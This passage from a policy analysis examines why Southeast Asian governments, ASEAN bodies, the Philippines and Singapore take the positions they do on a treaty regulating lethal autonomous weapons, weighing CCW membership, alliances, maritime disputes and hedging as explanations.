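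Fear of armed groups can explain what West African governments want a treaty to control, but it does not explain how they voted. Mali and Niger face some of the most dangerous jihadist groups in Africa, yet they voted no in 2023, while Nigeria and Burkina Faso, which are fighting related groups, did not. By 2025 Mali and Niger had dropped their opposition, though the insurgents were at least as strong as before.

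## Southeast Asia: neighbours without a common position

The African Group condemned autonomous weapons in 2018, and Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty at Belén in 2023. The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have published no comparable text. The Philippines helped start the cross-regional treaty group, Singapore prefers to keep discussing next steps, and most of the others have seldom spoken about these weapons individually.

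These differences do not appear in the votes in New York. No ASEAN member voted no or abstained in the First Committee in 2023 or 2025, or on the 2025 paragraph about future negotiations. None voted no in October 2026.

### What ASEAN has agreed

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) in Penang on 26 February 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). They recognised a need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", and agreed that accountability can never pass to machines, a principle the CCW parties had accepted in 2019. The statement does not mention autonomous weapons, the CCW or a treaty. Much of it is about acquiring more AI through joint research, training and technology transfer, and the ministers noted that their armed forces were already adopting AI. Malaysia's defence minister struck the same balance that October,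 saying that AI "must enhance security, not create new risks" (The Star, *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*, 2025).

The Philippines, the member that had done most for a treaty, chaired ASEAN in 2026 and could set the agenda. Yet the political and security part of the leaders' statement from the May summit (ASEAN, 2026) covers nuclear weapons, explosive remnants of war and online scams, but not autonomous weapons. The leaders mentioned AI as a tool for small businesses and health services. The Philippines had also listed AI among its priorities for the year's defence meetings, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). The last of these meetings ended on 29 October, and AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) does not mention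 any text on AI from that meeting.

The Philippines got further in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a wider body that includes China, India, Russia and the United States. In April 2026 it hosted the forum's disarmament meeting in Manila with Australia and New Zealand. Kmentt, speaking there for Austria, praised the decision to put autonomous weapons on the agenda and invited every government to the November review conference (*Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, 2026). In July the forum's foreign ministers agreed on a ten-year plan, the *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2026). One of its many action points is to promote cooperation on emerging technologies, including autonomous weapons "in relation to the work of" the GGE.

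This is probably the most explicit text on autonomous weapons to come out of an ASEAN-led body, but it is not an ASEAN position. Russia and the United States take part in the forum, and neither would have accepted a sentence in favour of a treaty. Governments carry out the plan voluntarily. The disarmament paragraphs in the chair's statement from the same July meeting (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2026) cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not autonomous ones.

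### How consensus limits the group

ASEAN's charter bases its decisions on consultation and consensus, and the Regional Forum does the same, moving "at a pace comfortable to all". As in the CCW, one member can block a text, so drafters tend to start with wording that no member will object to, such as references to responsible use and the exchange of best practices.

The need for consensus cannot be the only reason for ASEAN's silence. Caribbean governments also had to agree among themselves, and they called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. ASEAN's members managed something harder in 1995, when they signed a treaty making Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. None of them had or sought nuclear weapons, but several have or want weapons that a treaty on autonomous weapons might cover. *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate* (Liu, 2025) points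 out that the close-in guns on Vietnamese frigates could fit the GGE's definition. The loitering munitions (drones like Israel's Harpy) that have interested Indonesia and Malaysia could fit it too.

ASEAN's statements on conventional weapons reflect this interest. In October 2025 Cambodia's ambassador, speaking for all ASEAN members in the First Committee, recalled that states have "sovereign rights to acquire and manage" conventional arms for self-defence (Keo, 2025, *Statement by His Excellency Chhea Keo*). Five days later ASEAN aligned itself with a Non-Aligned Movement statement on the UN's disarmament bodies (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Statement by Singapore on Behalf of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*). The movement wants a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but aligning with its statement on another subject is hardly evidence that all eleven ASEAN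 members want one.

### Who is inside the convention

Only four of the eleven Southeast Asian states had joined the CCW by the end of 2025. The table shows membership alongside some of the possible causes identified in other regions.

| State | Party to the CCW | Maritime dispute with China | US treaty ally | In the cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cambodia | Yes | No | No | No |
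| Indonesia | No | Partly | No | No |
| Laos | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Myanmar | No | No | No | No |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2023 | No | No | No |
| Thailand | No (observer) | No | Yes | No |
| Timor-Leste | No | No | No | No |
| Vietnam | Signed only | Yes | No | No |

The first column follows Liu. Indonesia says it has no dispute with China, although China claims rights in waters that Indonesia regards as its own. Manila hosted a workshop in March 2025 for states outside the cluster munitions treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2025) lists six Southeast Asian governments among them, including Cambodia and Singapore.

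Kmentt told the April meeting that CCW membership was especially low in this region. Most of the governments outside the convention had stayed out for decades before autonomous weapons came up, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on the subject. Vietnam, for example, signed the convention in 1981 and has still not ratified it. States outside the convention can observe the GGE but cannot block a definition that covers their own weapons.

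Nonviolence International Southeast Asia's *AI Emerging Tech and LAWS Perspectives in Asia* (2021) reported that much of Asia had not settled on a national position. In 2025, Liu still found the region's positions and concerns unclear.

Indonesia speaks for the Non-Aligned Movement on disarmament in New York, so its diplomats may read out a demand for a treaty under a convention that Indonesia has never joined. In 2025, Myanmar's ambassador in New York represented the civilian government that the army had overthrown in 2021, so Myanmar's votes there don't indicate what the generals think.

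Thailand and Cambodia offer a small test of whether the weaker side in a rivalry wants rules more. They fought on their border in July 2025, and both used drones, but Thailand had a modern air force and was better equipped to win. In September, Thailand joined the call to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, although it was only an observer, while Cambodia, a full party, did not. Liu links Thailand's decision to concern about the drones used in the conflict. That may be right, but the same conflict did not lead Cambodia to join, and a shortage of diplomats could explain its silence just as well.

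### The Manila meeting

In December 2023 the Philippines invited governments from across the Indo-Pacific to a two-day meeting on autonomous weapons. Foreign secretary Enrique Manalo called for "ethical rules for the responsible use" of the technology, under a global structure built on existing treaties and the UN's work, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023). His proposal was gentler than the draft treaty his diplomats had helped to write the year before, probably because he was addressing guests who had not agreed to a treaty.

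The foreign affairs department records in *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* that the Philippines planned to publish a report of the participants' views. It did not plan a declaration like the one Costa Rica had obtained at Belén. This was realistic, since the region also includes India, Japan and South Korea. At a follow-up event with panellists from Pakistan, Singapore and Switzerland, participants saw a need to interest states outside the CCW, according to the department's *Philippines Elevates Voices from Indo-Pacific on Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

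The country's defence department and a campaign group, Nonviolence International Southeast Asia, helped to organise the Manila meeting. The department's involvement matters because it would have to give up any weapons that a treaty prohibited. The generals evidently did not object to their government leading the discussion, though this does not prove that they want a treaty.

### Why the Philippines

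The Philippines is less cautious about binding rules than might be expected from its security situation. Chinese ships have rammed its vessels and turned water cannon on them in the South China Sea, and it relies on a 1951 defence treaty with the United States. Japan and South Korea are in a similar position, and both are wary of binding rules.

Fear of losing an arms race with China probably doesn't explain why the Philippines has helped to draft a treaty, although Pakistan seems to prefer for that reason that neither it nor India has the weapons. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei also face China across disputed waters with forces much weaker than China's, and none of them has helped to draft a treaty. The Philippines even has better access to new weapons than they do, because the United States has supplied its navy with small uncrewed boats. Elsewhere, threatened states with a rich supplier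 tend to resist a treaty.

Perhaps the Philippines values rules more because it has used them. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in a case that the Philippines had brought. Vietnam has threatened to bring a case of its own but never has. China ignores the ruling, but Philippine governments have mostly concluded that a ruling wins them support abroad. In October 2026 defence secretary Gilberto Teodoro was still asking ASEAN and its eight partners to uphold international law (Angeles, 2026, *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus*). This fits a wish for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the link is an inference. In the published remarks from Manila, Manalo gave ethical reasons and did not present a treaty as protection against China.

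The Philippine constitution does not by itself explain the country's position. Adopted in 1987, after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, it renounces war as an instrument of national policy, makes generally accepted international law part of the law of the land and commits the country to freedom from nuclear weapons. But Japan's constitution renounces war in stronger terms, and Japan prefers non-binding rules. A text from 1987 also cannot explain why, in 2020, the Philippines was missing from Human Rights Watch's list of states calling for a ban but was helping to lead a treaty group.

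The Philippines has a long record of joining weapons treaties, including those on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but it is less committed to international law in general. President Rodrigo Duterte took the country out of the International Criminal Court in 2019, while the court's prosecutor was examining killings in his war on drugs. A year later, his diplomats were starting the treaty group. They seem to have had a good deal of freedom on a subject that did not threaten the president.

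Individual diplomats and campaigners may therefore explain more of the Philippine position than the constitution does. On 15 July 2021 the Philippine mission in Geneva and Nonviolence International Southeast Asia briefed the other ASEAN missions on fully autonomous weapons. The group's *Key Elements of the Treaty Banning Fully Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), which Stop Killer Robots funded, thanks Maria Teresa Almojuela, then an ambassador, for guidance. By the Manila meeting she was an assistant secretary in the foreign ministry and speaking for it on the same subject. Campaigners had also consulted officials and taken part in two national meetings for Stop Killer Robots' *Philippines LAWS Primer* (2021). Few foreign ministries in the region have had the same people working on autonomous weapons for so long, or such close contact with a campaign group.

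The Philippines was also seeking a Security Council seat for 2027–28, and *Opening Remarks of Hon. Enrique A. Manalo*, the foreign secretary's speech, ends by asking the guests for their support. The candidacy may help explain why the government spent money on a conference, much as Brazil's ambitions may explain its activity. It does not explain why the government chose this subject over many others that would have pleased the voting states.

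### Has the position held?

The Philippines began this work when its alliance with the United States was strained. In February 2020 President Duterte gave notice that he would end the agreement under which American troops visit the country, though he later relented. If Manila had felt free to ask for a treaty because relations were strained, closer relations should have made it more cautious.

For several years, closer military ties with the United States and confrontation with China did not stop the Philippines from supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. took office in June 2022 and in 2023 raised the number of bases open to American forces from five to nine. During the same period, the Philippines co-sponsored Draft Protocol VI, helped Austria bring the first General Assembly resolution and held the Manila meeting. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards with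 knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The Philippines still joined the treaty group's submission to the Secretary-General that year.

In 2025 the Philippines became less visible. It did not join the September statement in favour of negotiations, although Liu writes that it still supports a binding instrument. She suggests that the government may have disliked the wording or that its diplomats may have had too little time to consult the capital. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for November, when the Philippines also did not join the paper that 44 states supported. A year later, it was not among the seven states that proposed a protocol.

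The timing fits poorly with American pressure as a possible reason for the Philippines staying out of the September statement. The United States first voted against the General Assembly's resolution two months later, in November 2025, and the Philippines did not follow it by voting no or abstaining. The Philippines was also serving as a "friend of the chair" in the GGE, helping the chair to find agreement, and was about to chair ASEAN. Looking impartial helps a government in both roles. It kept promoting the subject in ways that suit such roles, through the April meeting in Manila and grants for delegates to attend the GGE in August 2026.

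The Philippines still wants a treaty despite more trouble at sea and closer ties with Washington, but it is unclear whether it is still willing to lead. Tension with China remained high at the October 2026 ASEAN defence meeting, where China accused an unnamed "self-serving" Philippine politician of obstructing its participation, according to AsiaOne's *Philippines-China tensions resurface at the close of ASEAN defence gathering* (2026).

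Southeast Asia raises another problem for the alliance explanation. Of the 34 American allies counted earlier, only the Philippines and Thailand have joined the nuclear ban treaty, which the United States opposes much more strongly than any resolution on autonomous weapons. Both have also asked for some kind of negotiations on autonomous weapons. Neither belongs to an alliance with joint nuclear planning, as NATO members do, and their defence treaties with the United States seem to restrict them less than Poland's or Japan's do.

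### Singapore

Singapore joined the CCW in 2023, ten years after the parties took up autonomous weapons, and quickly became one of the region's two most active participants. Liu reports that Austria and others have praised its delegates for bringing practical examples to the GGE. In September 2025 Singapore did not join the call for negotiations, and it signed on to a statement with Australia, Britain, Canada and others about considering the next steps.

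A shortage of soldiers gives Singapore a strong reason to want autonomous systems. It relies on conscripts and has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. The Diplomat's *Weaponized AI in Southeast Asia* (2019) described it as seeking the most combat effectiveness from the fewest people. Singapore has also held back from other weapons bans, abstaining on the nuclear ban in 2017 and staying outside the cluster munitions treaty. It therefore has good reason to join the CCW, where it can block a definition that would cover its own equipment.

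Singapore declined to call for negotiations in September 2025, but a month later it aligned itself with a statement on conventional weapons by the Non-Aligned Movement, which supports a treaty (Koh 2025, *Statement by Ariel Koh, Delegate to the 80th UN General Assembly*).

### Hedging or indifference

Scholars of Southeast Asia often explain its governments' caution as hedging. A state hedges when it keeps good relations with rival powers, so that it depends on neither and is on good terms with whichever prevails. Vietnam, for example, buys Russian arms, trades heavily with China and welcomes American warships, and its defence policy rules out siding with one country against another. A hedging government would be expected to avoid positions that one of the powers would resent. An indifferent government would also keep quiet, but because it has no view it thinks worth defending.

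Governments that hedge between the United States and China face no obvious choice between them on autonomous weapons. The United States opposes a treaty, while China says it supports a narrow ban and abstains on the resolutions. Calling for strict rules might irritate both, but it would not mean siding with one against the other. Voting yes in 2025 carried some risk of annoying Washington, but no Southeast Asian government switched to abstaining. Cambodia and Laos, which depend heavily on Chinese loans and investment, did not follow China in abstaining.

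ASEAN's behaviour on the South China Sea also counts against hedging as an explanation for its silence on autonomous weapons. Beijing and Washington are direct rivals there, and a careless phrase can offend either, yet ASEAN governments write about the sea at length, in careful language. The July 2026 statement from the Regional Forum has a long paragraph on it, including a hope of finishing a code of conduct within the year. If fear of the great powers kept ASEAN quiet, it should say less about the sea than about autonomous weapons. It says more, which suggests that most members care less about the weapons.

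Officials and researchers in the region are nonetheless paying attention to military AI. Vietnam's National Defence Journal published a full article on the Penang statement, *On ASEAN cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence in defence sector* (2025). In a paper from the Singapore research school RSIS, ASEAN defence institutes called the gap in AI capacity between members a key challenge. Ngô, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, has warned that loitering munitions and ground robots could turn the next Cambodian–Thai border clash deadly within seconds, and argues for an ASEAN agreement. But they mostly lack a reason to spend diplomats' time on a convention that their governments have not joined.

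Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam most likely take the positions they do because the Geneva talks are a low priority for them and they want to stay free to buy autonomous weapons. Hedging between the United States and China may still affect where they buy them. CNA's *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US defence secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new defence framework between the United States and ASEAN, with more surveillance at sea and closer naval coordination. If a government accepts American uncrewed systems under such a scheme, or refuses them for fear of offending China, analysts will be able to observe its hedging. Its position on a treaty may then depend on what it has bought.

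Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027, as the GGE starts to draft. Singapore has the expertise to get autonomous weapons included in a joint text, but given its choices in 2025, it seems more likely to propose good practices than a call for a protocol.
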